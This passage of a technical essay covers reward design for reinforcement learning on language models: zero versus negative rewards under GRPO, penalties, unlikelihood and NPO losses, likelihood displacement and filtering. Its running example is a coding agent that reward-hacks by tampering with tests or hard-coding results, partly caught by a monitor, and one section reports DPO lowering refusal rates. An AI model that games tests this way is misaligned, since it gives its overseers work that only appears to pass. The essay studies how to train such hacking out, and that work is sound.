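|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | +1.73 | −0.58 each | −0.58 |
| (1, 0, 0, −1) | +1.41 | 0 each | −1.41 |

If a hack scores zero, training discourages it exactly as much as an honest failure. Scoring the hack −1 instead makes training discourage it more than an honest failure. It also lowers the group average to the honest failures' score, so training no longer discourages those failures.

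The eight coding attempts from the first section show all the treatments together:

| Attempt | No intervention | Withheld reward | Penalty | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the bug (3 attempts) | +1.00 | +1.29 | +1.13 | +1.15 |
| Fails honestly (4 attempts) | −1.00 | −0.77 | −0.38 | −0.87 |
| Tampers with the tests (1 attempt) | +1.00 | −0.77 | −1.89 | none |

Withheld reward and filtering are identical without a baseline, but they differ with one. In a simplified policy where every complete output has its own logit, making one output more likely slightly lowers the logits of all the others, and making it less likely raises them. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so these side effects cancel, and each output's logit moves in proportion to its own advantage. Filtering therefore leaves the tampering output's logit unchanged, while withheld reward lowers it. A real language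 model computes all its outputs from shared weights, so a filtered behavior can still become more or less likely when training changes the probability of similar outputs.

The effect of a zero reward also depends on the other rewards in the group. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien et al., 2026) shows that when a fraction $p$ of rollouts succeed and rewards are 1 or 0, subtracting the group average gives each success an advantage of $1-p$ and each failure $-p$. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a single failure in a group of eight has an advantage of −2.65, while seven failures in a group of eight have an advantage of −0.38 each. Withholding reward is therefore a stronger deterrent on tasks the model usually solves than on tasks it rarely solves.

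### More than two kinds of outcome

Many tasks have a third outcome besides success and failure. A coding agent, for example, might be able to stop and report that it could not fix the bug. If a correct fix scores 1, and reporting failure and submitting a wrong fix both score 0, attempting a fix can never do worse than reporting failure. If a wrong fix scores −1 instead, an attempt that succeeds with probability $p$ earns $2p-1$ on average, so reporting failure is better when $p$ is below 50%. A larger penalty raises this threshold. With a score of −3 for a wrong fix, reporting failure is better when $p$ is below 75%.

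The same calculation applies to a monitor that misses some hacks. Suppose it catches a fraction $d$ of tampering attempts, and the rest keep their reward of 1. If caught attempts score 0, tampering earns $1-d$ on average, which is never less than the 0 for an honest failure, so withholding reward creates no incentive to fail honestly. If caught attempts score −1, the average is $1-2d$, and tampering scores worse than honest failure once the monitor catches more than half of the attempts.

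### Groups with no good rollout

GRPO compares rewards within a group, so equal rewards produce no change, whether they are all 0 or all −1. If a coding model tampers in all eight attempts at a task and the monitor catches all eight, the penalty has no effect, however large it is. A fixed baseline, such as 0, would avoid this because every −1 would still lower the probability of tampering.

The choice between 0 and −1 does matter in a group of seven honest failures and one hack. Scoring the hack 0 makes all eight rewards equal, so the model learns nothing from the group. Scoring it −1 gives the hack an advantage of −2.65 and each honest failure +0.38. A penalty can therefore discourage tampering before the model has solved a task, but it does so partly by making honest failures more likely.

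Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, measured how many successes training needs by rewarding models only for producing an exact movie quotation. A model that started with about a 3.5% chance of producing it made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. Another, which started with about a 0.5% chance, never learned it. They also tested giving partial credit based on how many single-character edits separated the output from the quotation. They conclude that a sufficiently detailed and accurate reward can teach a model behavior it would almost never have produced by chance.

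### Reward shaping and tasks of different lengths

Partial credit of this kind is called reward shaping, and it risks changing which policy earns the most. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows which changes to the reward leave the best policy the same. One is the positive linear transformation familiar from utility theory, which multiplies the value of every outcome by the same positive number and adds the same constant. Scoring right and wrong answers (1, 0) therefore gives the same best policy as scoring them (1, −1).

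The other safe change is a bonus based on progress. The developer assigns each state $s$ of the task a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays the agent for changes in potential. A move from state $s$ to state $s'$ earns an extra

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, equal to 1 if there is none. Suppose the potential of a repair rises by 0.1 with each useful step and returns to 0 when the rollout ends. Each useful step then earns 0.1, undoing the step costs 0.1, and the end of the rollout takes back whatever is left. The agent gets guidance along the way, but the total for every complete rollout is the same as before. Ng and colleagues proved that any other added reward can make a worse policy look best in some tasks, unless the developer knows more about how the task works. They also traced some well-known failures of reward shaping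 to bonuses of the unsafe kind.

A small penalty per step can easily break this rule. Suppose an agent can solve a task in ten steps for a reward of 1, or quit after one step for 0. If the developer subtracts 0.2 per step to discourage wasted effort, the total reward is $1 - 10 \times 0.2 = -1.0$ for solving the task and −0.2 for quitting, so the best policy is to quit. Solving the task remains better only if the penalty per step is below one ninth, or about 0.11. The penalty would have been harmless if the developer had subtracted it once per rollout, or if every rollout had the same number of steps.

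A penalty for tampering is a different kind of change, because the developer wants it to alter which policy is best. Scoring every hack 0 is enough when the model can solve the task honestly, since an honest repair scores 1. But when the model can't solve the task, tampering and honest failure both score 0, and only a negative score for tampering makes honest failure the better option.

### An experiment that changed only the penalty

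Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) compared zero and negative reward directly in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B to turn written descriptions of business procedures into process models, a kind of flowchart. A valid flowchart received the average of three scores from 0 to 1 for following the rules of the notation, being easy to understand and matching the description. An invalid output, such as one the software could not read, received −1 in one version of the training and 0 in the other.

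Both models first went through supervised fine-tuning on 1,552 examples. Reinforcement learning then used an algorithm that normalizes rewards within a group as GRPO does, with four outputs per description. Rombach and colleagues tested the results on 105 new descriptions:

| Model | Score for invalid output | Follows the rules | Easy to understand | Matches the description | Valid outputs (of 105) |
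|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1 | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0.917 | 0.931 | 0.594 | 99 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | −1 | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 | 101 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0 | 0.750 | 0.964 | 0.547 | 104 |

The choice made no significant difference to any of Llama's three quality scores, but it changed all three of Qwen's. Without the penalty, Qwen settled on one small, simple flowchart structure and used it for nearly every description. This structure satisfied about 12 of the 16 notation rules each time, and the standard deviation of the rule score was only 0.002. It was also a poor way to earn reward, since its three scores average about 0.75, compared with 0.79 for the model trained with the penalty.

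In Rombach and colleagues' tests, Llama produced only 36 valid outputs out of 105 after supervised fine-tuning, and Qwen produced 78. This doesn't fit well with their suggestion that the penalty had little to act on because Llama was already producing valid outputs reliably. Qwen's single template was valid 104 times out of 105, so a penalty for invalid outputs would rarely have applied to it. That also casts doubt on their suggestion that the penalty kept Qwen's outputs varied because different descriptions need different structures to be valid.

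Another possible explanation is the normalization. Suppose three valid outputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and a fourth is invalid. If the invalid output scores 0, its advantage is −1.70 and the valid ones get 0.85, 0.57 and 0.28. If it scores −1, its advantage barely changes, to −1.72, but the valid ones move closer together, to 0.70, 0.57 and 0.45. The penalty therefore does little more to discourage invalid outputs and mainly weakens the preference for whichever valid output scores slightly higher, which could slow the drift toward a single template. The experiment did not test this.

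The result for Qwen is large, but it needs to be replicated. Each trained model produced only one output per test description. Rombach and colleagues also trained Llama twice with mathematically identical rewards, implemented in separate code, and the two versions' rule scores still differed by 0.059. The penalty's effect on Qwen's rule score was 0.138, more than twice that difference. When the researchers skipped supervised fine-tuning, Qwen again had a higher rule score with the penalty, but the direction reversed for Llama, which scored 0.664 with the penalty and 0.850 without it.

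### When the penalty is too large

Raising the penalty further makes the compression worse. In the earlier group of one correct answer, two honest failures and one hack, suppose the hack scores −100. Its advantage is −1.73, the lowest value possible in a group of four and not far below the −1.41 it had with a score of −1. The correct answer now gets +0.59 and the honest failures +0.57. Training still discourages the hack, but it barely favors the correct answer over the honest failures.

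In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to write social media posts about news articles. Under heavy penalties, the model began giving trivial answers. After about 100 steps of their first long run, all eight responses to a prompt had become identical, each consisting of the article's title and a link. Identical responses earn identical rewards, which leaves no advantage to push the model toward anything else. This is a simpler explanation than the one Krishnan and Evans give, that the model had found safety in updates of zero, and nothing in training rewards a zero update.

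Krishnan and Evans already penalized the model for copying the prompt, and they added penalties for repetition and for responses that were too similar. A single response could trigger several penalties at once, which together outweighed the positive rewards, typically between 0.1 and 0.8. The model began to copy its prompt, then its standing instructions, then other familiar text. Krishnan and Evans cut the penalties by 60 to 75% and recommend keeping the largest combined penalty below half the typical positive reward.

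The report is informal and doesn't separate the effect of the penalties from that of the other changes. It gives the original maximum penalty as −0.85 in one place and as −2.8, later cut to −0.85, in another. Even −0.85 is larger in magnitude than the biggest typical reward, so the fix did not follow the rule the report recommends.

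## What happens when an output's probability is pushed down

When training makes an output less likely, the softmax function determines which other outputs gain. If training could adjust the logits directly, a step that makes output $a$ more likely would change the logit $z_j$ of each output $j$ in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial \log p_a}{\partial z_j} = \begin{cases} 1-p_a & \text{if } j=a,\\ -p_j & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

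A penalty reverses the signs. It lowers the logit of $a$ by $1-p_a$ and raises every other logit by that output's current probability.

Suppose a model chooses among three answers. The bad answer, A, has a probability of 0.6, and the alternatives B and C have 0.3 and 0.1. One penalty step of size 1 on A changes the logits of A, B and C by −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1. Training on C instead, with the same step size, changes them by −0.6, −0.3 and +0.9.

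| | A (bad) | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After penalizing A | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| After training on C | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

The penalty lowers A's probability by 0.16, and 0.14 of that goes to B, which was already the likelier alternative. If A is editing the test script and B is hard-coding the expected results, the penalty has mostly replaced one hack with another. Training on C lowers A's probability slightly more than the penalty does and shifts it to C, the output the developer wants. However, this requires an example of C, while a penalty requires only a flagged example of A.

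*Improving Reasoning Ability via Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation under Positive Rollouts* (2026) calls the downward push on the other answers a "probability tax". Each incorrect response loses probability in proportion to how likely it already was, so the most likely one loses the most.

Training a real language model on a good answer less reliably lowers the probability of other answers, because the model's shared weights also make similar answers more likely. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) found that during supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses, the rejected responses to the same questions became slightly more likely at first and only later became less likely.

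In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) found a similar weakness. They fine-tuned the model Mistral 7B on correct answers to grade-school science questions. The correct answers became more likely, but the plausible wrong ones hardly became less likely. They then fine-tuned a second version on wrong answers and ranked the options in each test question by the difference between the two versions' log-likelihoods. Accuracy rose from 66% to 81%. This suggests that training on good examples alone can leave plausible wrong answers almost as likely as before. It doesn't test a penalty, since the second version learned to make wrong answers more likely, and the two versions together can only rank the options they are given.

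### The penalty as a loss function

Ordinary training minimizes $-\log p$ for an output the developer wants. The simplest penalty is gradient ascent, which increases $-\log p$ for an unwanted output, or equivalently minimizes $\log p$. That quantity falls without limit as $p$ approaches zero, and the push on the logit, $1-p$, gets stronger as the output becomes less likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that flipping the sign this way gives up the convergence guarantees of ordinary gradient descent. Negative gradients are still common, occurring in GRPO, in preference training and in unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model.

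An older alternative is the unlikelihood loss,

$$-\log(1-p),$$

which falls to zero as $p$ does and then stops. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced it because language models of the time repeated themselves. When their model always chose the most likely next token, 43% of the short token sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. Their first version penalized every token that had already appeared in the passage, except where that token really did come next. A second version had the model write a continuation and penalized the tokens that formed repeated phrases. Fewer than 1,500 updates of this kind substantially reduced the repetition.

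Welleck and colleagues combined the penalty with the ordinary loss on the correct next token, so training also showed the model what to produce instead. On its own, the penalty pushes the unwanted token's logit down by the token's probability $p$, so it acts strongly on a likely token and hardly at all on a rare one, the opposite of gradient ascent.

Negative preference optimization (NPO), a method from unlearning research, is a tamer form of gradient ascent. If $p_0$ is the output's probability before training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a setting the developer chooses, the loss is

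$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{p}{p_0}\right).$$

NPO's gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by $2p^\beta/(p^\beta+p_0^\beta)$. This weight equals 1 at the start and shrinks toward 0 as the output's probability $p$ falls below its starting value $p_0$. The table gives the downward push on the logit for an output whose probability starts at 0.6, with $\beta=1$ for NPO.

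| Current probability | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

How much NPO's push weakens as an output becomes less likely depends on $\beta$. After a thousandfold fall in probability, the weight is about 0.002 with $\beta=1$ but still 0.67 with $\beta=0.1$. NPO also measures the fall relative to the output's starting probability, so it initially pushes down an output that starts at 0.001 with the full strength of gradient ascent, while the unlikelihood loss barely pushes it at all.

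### Training on mistakes alone

Zhu and colleagues tested whether a model can learn mathematics from penalties alone, which don't specify what should replace a mistake. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems, sampling eight rollouts for each of 1,024 problems per batch. Positive-only training used only the correct rollouts, with a reward of +1, and negative-only training used only the incorrect ones, with a reward of −1. For comparison, they also ran GRPO and PPO, an older algorithm that estimates its baseline with a critic. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts, on three sets of test problems.

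| Training | MATH, 1 | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 | AIME 2025, 256 | AMC23, 1 | AMC23, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Positive-only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Negative-only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Negative-only training scored within a point of PPO on MATH in a single attempt, although it never reinforced a correct answer. It also preserved the untrained model's success rate over 256 attempts. Positive-only training improved single attempts but narrowed the range of solutions the model tried, and it did worse than the untrained model on MATH with as few as four attempts. The MATH figures deserve the most weight because the other benchmarks are small. AIME 2025 has 30 problems and AMC23 has 40, so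 the gap between positive-only and negative-only training at 256 attempts is three problems on each.

Zhu and colleagues trained and tested the second model, Qwen3-4B, with its "thinking" mode, in which it writes out long reasoning, turned off. Negative-only training brought it to 94.0% on MATH in one attempt and 98.0% in 64, nearly the same as GRPO (93.9% and 98.2%) and its thinking mode (94.5% and 97.8%). Positive-only training did not improve the model, and clearly worsened its results over many attempts on MATH and AMC23.

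Zhu and colleagues explain these results by how softmax redistributes probability. Penalizing a wrong step moves probability to the alternatives the model already favors, which are good ones if the model has had good mathematical training. But if a coding model has learned several ways of cheating, penalizing one may shift probability to another.

### Why the two treatments should have given the same result

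There is a puzzle in these results. Positive-only training maximizes the probability of a correct answer. Negative-only training minimizes the probability of an incorrect one. Those probabilities sum to 1, so

$$\nabla P(\text{correct}) = \nabla\big(1-P(\text{incorrect})\big) = -\nabla P(\text{incorrect}),$$

and the two objectives have exactly the same gradient. In terms of the baseline, rewards of (1, 0) and (0, −1) differ only by a constant.

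The three answers show how this fits with the earlier example. Let C be correct and let both A and B be wrong. Each answer contributes to the average update in proportion to how often the model samples it:

| Contribution to the average update | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalizing A when sampled | −0.24 | +0.18 | +0.06 |
| Penalizing B when sampled | +0.18 | −0.21 | +0.03 |
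| Both penalties together | −0.06 | −0.03 | +0.09 |
| Rewarding C when sampled | −0.06 | −0.03 | +0.09 |

The penalty on B more than cancels what B gains from the penalty on A, but only if the grader catches every wrong answer. Checking the final answer in mathematics comes close to this. If a monitor flags A and misses B, only the first row applies, and B gains the most.

With exact gradients, then, the positive-only and negative-only models would have been identical. The difference between them has to come from practical details.

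Sampling noise is the most obvious candidate for why positive-only training makes outputs less varied. Suppose a problem has two equally good solutions, each with a probability of 0.5, and the model never gets it wrong. The exact gradient is zero, but in positive-only training without a baseline, one sampled solution and a step of size 1 shift the probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27. The favored solution is then more likely to be sampled again, so chance alone can drive the other one out. Negative-only training makes no update because there are no mistakes to penalize. This matches the measurements by Zhu and colleagues, in which the entropy of the model's outputs, a measure of their variety, dropped quickly in positive-only training and stayed close to its original level in negative-only training.

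If a model solves a hard problem 5% of the time, about two thirds of groups of eight rollouts will contain no correct one by chance. The model learns nothing from those groups under positive-only training, while negative-only training penalizes all eight rollouts in each.

The mix of correct and incorrect rollouts in a batch may matter too. Positive-only training discards incorrect rollouts and negative-only training discards correct ones, so as the model improves, positive-only batches grow and negative-only batches shrink. If the software averages the loss over only the rollouts it keeps, and 10% of the rollouts are correct, positive-only training gives each correct rollout ten times the weight it would have in an average over the full batch.

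The loss also divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens, so short answers get more reinforcement than long ones when correct and a larger penalty when wrong. This breaks the exact equivalence and should make positive-only models terser and negative-only models wordier. Tang, Zhan and colleagues observed this pattern in their training runs (*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, 2025), though they attribute it to positive rewards favoring efficient solutions.

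Zhu and colleagues took several update steps on each batch, so the later steps used rollouts from a slightly outdated policy. They also stopped pushing a token once its probability had risen or fallen by 20%. A token at 0.5 can therefore lose 0.1, while one at 0.001 can gain only 0.0002, so the limit restrains the reward for a rare token more than the penalty for a common one.

Optimizers such as Adam add another distortion, because they rescale each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. A weak but consistent signal can therefore produce steps as large as a strong one. Tang and colleagues found that doubling the weight on correct rollouts had much the same effect as halving the weight on incorrect ones, so only the ratio of the two weights seemed to matter. An optimizer that rescales its steps would produce this result.

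Zhu and colleagues did not vary these details one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. The comparison with GRPO and PPO is even less controlled, because those runs included a penalty for drifting from the original model and the other two did not. They also tested a mixture that gave correct rollouts a weight of 0.1 and incorrect ones a weight of 1. With exact gradients, this would be equivalent to using a smaller step size. In practice, the model trained with it solved 76.6% of MATH problems in one attempt and 96.7% in 256, among the best results on both measures.

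Other results make negative-only training look less dependable. Zhu and colleagues saw its performance decline after hundreds of steps, while training on the mixture showed no such decline. Tang and colleagues later repeated the comparison on three models. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on either kind of rollout helped, but using both worked better, and negative-only training matched but did not beat the full method over 32 attempts. On a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, training on either kind alone made performance worse.

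When Qwen3-8B-Base was trained only on correct rollouts, it began to guess answers without working through the problem. Its reward fluctuated when it was trained only on incorrect rollouts, and its output eventually turned into garbled characters. Tang and colleagues suggest that the penalties kept moving probability away from likely tokens until irrelevant ones became likely enough to be sampled. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they got their best validation results by giving correct rollouts half the weight of incorrect ones.

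### Penalizing something already unlikely

In the opening example, the developer penalized the most likely answer. Now suppose the most likely answer is A, which may be good or bad, and the developer penalizes C, which has a probability of only 0.1.

| | A | B | C (penalized) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After gradient ascent | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| After an unlikelihood step | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

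Gradient ascent lowers the probability of C, but B's also falls, although it wasn't penalized. A gains 0.11, more than C lost. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove for a simple softmax classifier that the probability of the penalized output always falls and that of the most likely other output always rises. The remaining outputs tend to become less likely too, especially if the distribution was concentrated on one output or the penalized output was rare. The unlikelihood step causes almost no squeezing here because it pushes so weakly on a rare output.

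The loss that Zhu and colleagues trained with does not offer similar protection, because it divides by the token's old probability. This cancels the factor in their analysis that scales the push on a wrong token by that token's probability. On the first step after sampling, a rare token that was sampled therefore gets almost the full push of gradient ascent. On-policy training is safer mainly because it seldom samples rare tokens.

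A fixed dataset has no such safeguard. Ren and Sutherland studied Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the best-known form of preference training. For a chosen output $y^+$ and a rejected output $y^-$, DPO minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y^+)}{p_0(y^+)}-\log\frac{p(y^-)}{p_0(y^-)}\right]\right),$$

where $p_0$ again gives the probability before this training. Other models or people wrote the outputs in their datasets, so the rejected ones were often unlikely from the start. As training went on, almost every response that Ren and Sutherland tracked became less likely, including the chosen ones and paraphrases of both.

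Ren and Sutherland found the missing probability in the model's own top choice for each token. Over eight epochs, or passes through the data, the average log-likelihood of these top choices rose from −113 to −63. The log-likelihood of the chosen responses had risen more slowly even during supervised fine-tuning, from −130 to −90. The top choices don't necessarily make a good response. Ren and Sutherland suggest that concentrating probability on them may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training.

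Their remedy was to start with supervised fine-tuning on both the chosen and the rejected responses, so that the rejected ones were no longer rare when DPO began to push them down. At first, the resulting model was slightly worse than one trained the usual way, but after four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred its responses to the other model's 69% of the time, and Claude did so 60% of the time. The rejected responses in these datasets were often reasonable answers that were only slightly less preferred. Applying the same remedy to test tampering, however, would mean first teaching the model to tamper, and few developers would want to risk that.

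*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) found squeezing in vision-language models and traced it to "easy negatives", rejected responses to which the model already assigns very low probability. DPO reduces its updates once a pair is well separated, but often not enough to make the gradient from the rejected response small. Squeezing is therefore a reason to follow Arnal et al.'s advice to emphasize good examples when the data come from a source other than the model being trained.

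### When the preferred output loses too

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected outputs. If the log-probability of the chosen output falls by 5 and that of the rejected one falls by 20, the loss improves, even though the model has become less likely to produce the response the developer wanted. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is harmless if the probability moves to an equally good output, such as a paraphrase of the chosen response, but they describe it as catastrophic if the probability moves to a much worse one.

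The simplest experiment in "Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" trained a model on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, with one-word answers. OLMo-1B initially gave "No" a probability of 0.85. Training it to prefer "No" over "Never" reduced the probability of "No" to as low as 0.01, while the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the probability of "Sure" dropped from 0.98 to 0.39, and the words that became more likely included "No" and "Never".

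Squeezing isn't the whole explanation, because it doesn't predict an opposite meaning. A language model represents each token as a vector, and training on a pair moves the model's internal state along the difference between the two vectors. Other tokens gain according to how well their vectors line up with that difference. Suppose the first coordinate stands for agreement and the second for some other trait, with "No" at (−1, 1), "Never" at (−2, 0) and "Yes" at (1, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (1, 1). The inner products with this direction are 0 for "No", −2 for "Never" and 2 for "Yes". The training widens the gap between "No" and "Never" as intended, but "Yes" gains the most, because the negation shared by the two answers cancels out. (A real model's token vectors also change during training, which this leaves out.)

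For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts displacement. If $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the sums of the model's internal states over the chosen and rejected responses, the score is

$$\langle h^+,h^-\rangle-\lVert h^+\rVert^2.$$

A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly. Razin and colleagues ranked pairs from a standard preference dataset by this score and trained models on different parts of the ranking. The chosen responses lost more probability when the models were trained on higher-scoring pairs. The number of characters that differ between the responses did not predict these losses.

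The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to each request, and a judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not. They ranked refusals above other responses and used a reward model to break ties. Both models already refused often, so more than 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals, and DPO pushed down the probability of one of them. The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The drops were similar on new prompts.

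Razin and colleagues fixed this by removing the problematic pairs. When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, refusal rates rose, and keeping up to 15% also worked. Adding an ordinary supervised loss on the chosen response also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. These results are a reason not to penalize an acceptable response merely because another is slightly better.

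These pairs came from the models themselves, so sampling on-policy doesn't prevent displacement. Displacement also occurs in GRPO. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, report that correct responses sometimes gain very little probability during training, or even lose some. A likely reason is that a wrong solution often shares most of its steps with a correct one, so penalizing the whole rollout lowers the probability of those steps too.

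Similar pairs can still be useful. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write convincing mathematical solutions with wrong final answers, then used these as the rejected responses in DPO. This was the only way they tried of using wrong solutions that improved on plain reinforcement learning for all three models. The average gain for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was about two percentage points.

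Hamdan and Yuret also found that models learned more from plausible wrong answers than from irrelevant text. A sound proof and a subtly flawed one, unlike two refusals, differ in the respect the developer cares about, so this finding doesn't necessarily contradict Razin and colleagues' advice to use clearly distinct pairs, although it may seem to. Di and colleagues also measured accuracy, which can improve even if the particular chosen solutions become less likely.

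### Bad outputs too rare to penalize

Reinforcement learning can only penalize outputs that the model samples. Suppose an output has a probability of one in a million, and training uses batches of 8,192 rollouts, as Zhu and colleagues did. After 100 batches, there is a 44% chance that the model has never sampled the output. If it hasn't, training on other outputs may still lower the output's probability indirectly.

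Progress also slows as a bad output gets rarer. In the earlier two-output policy, the average update of $p(1-p)$ roughly equals the bad output's probability when that probability is small. With steps of size 1, the probability falls to about $1/t$ after $t$ steps. Lowering it from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 takes about 900 steps, and lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes another 9,000.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, address this with a method called RePULSe. It trains a second model, the proposal, to find bad outputs that the policy might still produce. The proposal aims at the distribution

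$$\sigma(y)\propto p(y)\,e^{-\beta r(y)},$$

where $p(y)$ is the policy's probability for output $y$, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the distribution favors low rewards. If a good output has a reward of 5 and a probability of 0.999, and a bad one has a reward of −5 and a probability of 0.001, then with $\beta=1$ the bad output makes up about 96% of the target distribution. Because $p(y)$ is part of the formula, the search concentrates on bad outputs within the policy's reach.

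Each training step then has two parts. The policy samples its own rollouts and learns from their rewards as usual. The proposal also generates outputs. The method weights these to match the target distribution more closely, then uses gradient ascent to lower the policy's probability of producing them. The proposal keeps training alongside the policy, so it can shift to other kinds of bad output when one kind has become rare. Its loss favors covering many kinds of bad output over finding a single very bad one.

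Zhao and colleagues first tested this on a small model completing "This man is a" with just two tokens, so they could calculate the exact total probability of a list of mostly swear words. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced that probability quickly, then lowered it little further. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

Two chat models, with 135 million and about a billion parameters, were then trained on 20,000 ordinary and adversarial prompts. An output counted as bad if a reward model scored it below a fixed threshold. Among the settings with few bad outputs, RePULSe gave a better combination of average performance and safety than the alternatives. It used half as many policy updates, because half of its samples came from the proposal. A version that looked for bad outputs among the policy's own samples did less well, which supports the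 idea that finding them is the bottleneck. RePULSe also seemed to make the models harder to break with an automated attack that appends a misleading string to the prompt, though that test used only ten prompts.

Gradient ascent on rare outputs causes the worst squeezing. The small experiment suggests this need not be a problem here, because by the time the bad outputs are rare, the policy's most likely outputs are usually good. Squeezing probability toward them therefore does little harm. The ordinary reward term also keeps correcting the policy. In the larger experiments, a fairly strong penalty for drifting from the original model limited the damage further.

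That strong penalty also brought training close to finished within the available computing budget. With a weaker one, RePULSe fell far behind ordinary methods that had twice as many policy updates. Zhao and colleagues expect the search to be harder in a model that rarely produces bad outputs to begin with, because the proposal has little to learn from. If the search works in a capable model, it also produces a second model trained to generate harmful text, which the developer has to keep from leaking.

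## Leaving unwanted examples out of the training data

A penalty can backfire because the probability it takes from one bad output may go to another. Filtering carries less of this risk because training doesn't directly lower the probability of the examples that were removed. But the model also learns nothing from a missing example, so the result depends on what it already knows and what it learns from the remaining examples.

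Developers filter at two points. The first is pretraining, where a filter removes documents before the model has learned from them. If a fact appears only in those documents, the model never learns it, so no prompt can elicit it. But the filter has to catch nearly every copy, and the developer has to decide what to remove before spending most of the training budget.

Rejection sampling filters the model's own outputs before fine-tuning, so it starts from a model that already has the behavior. Suppose a coding model tampers with the tests in a fraction $q$ of its attempts, and the developer fine-tunes it on the honest ones. The average update is

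$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)\mid y\text{ honest}\big]=\frac{\sum_{\text{honest}}\nabla\pi(y)}{1-q}=\nabla\log(1-q),$$

which is the direction that makes honest attempts as a whole more likely. Tampering becomes less likely even though the model never trains on an example of it. In the two-output policy from earlier, the push on the logit gap equals $q$. It is 0.28 when the model tampers 28% of the time, but only 0.001 when it tampers once in a thousand attempts. Rejection sampling can therefore make a common behavior rare, but it does little to a rare one, and it gives the model no reason to lose the underlying skill.

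Filtering also changes the mix of tasks in the training set. If the model tampers in 90% of its attempts at some task and the developer samples ten attempts, there is a 35% chance that none is honest and the task drops out. The tasks where the model most needs an honest example are the most likely to disappear.

### An early comparison of the methods

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared filtering with four other ways of handling unwanted text during pretraining. They trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. Separate experiments targeted toxic language, personal information, and Python code that broke the official style guide. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of code.

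| Method | Treatment of low-scoring text |
|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | Imitate it like any other text |
| Filtering | Drop every document with a low average score |
| Conditional training | Label each segment "good" or "bad" and imitate both |
| Unlikelihood | Lower the probability of its tokens |
| Reward-weighted regression | Imitate it with a smaller weight |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Imitate it with a weight that depends on how far its score falls below the model's own estimate |

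In conditional training, the labels are special tokens placed before each segment. The model learns what tends to follow each label, and when generating text, the developer puts the "good" label at the start. This way, the model can learn vocabulary, grammar and facts from bad text without producing similar text under the "good" label.

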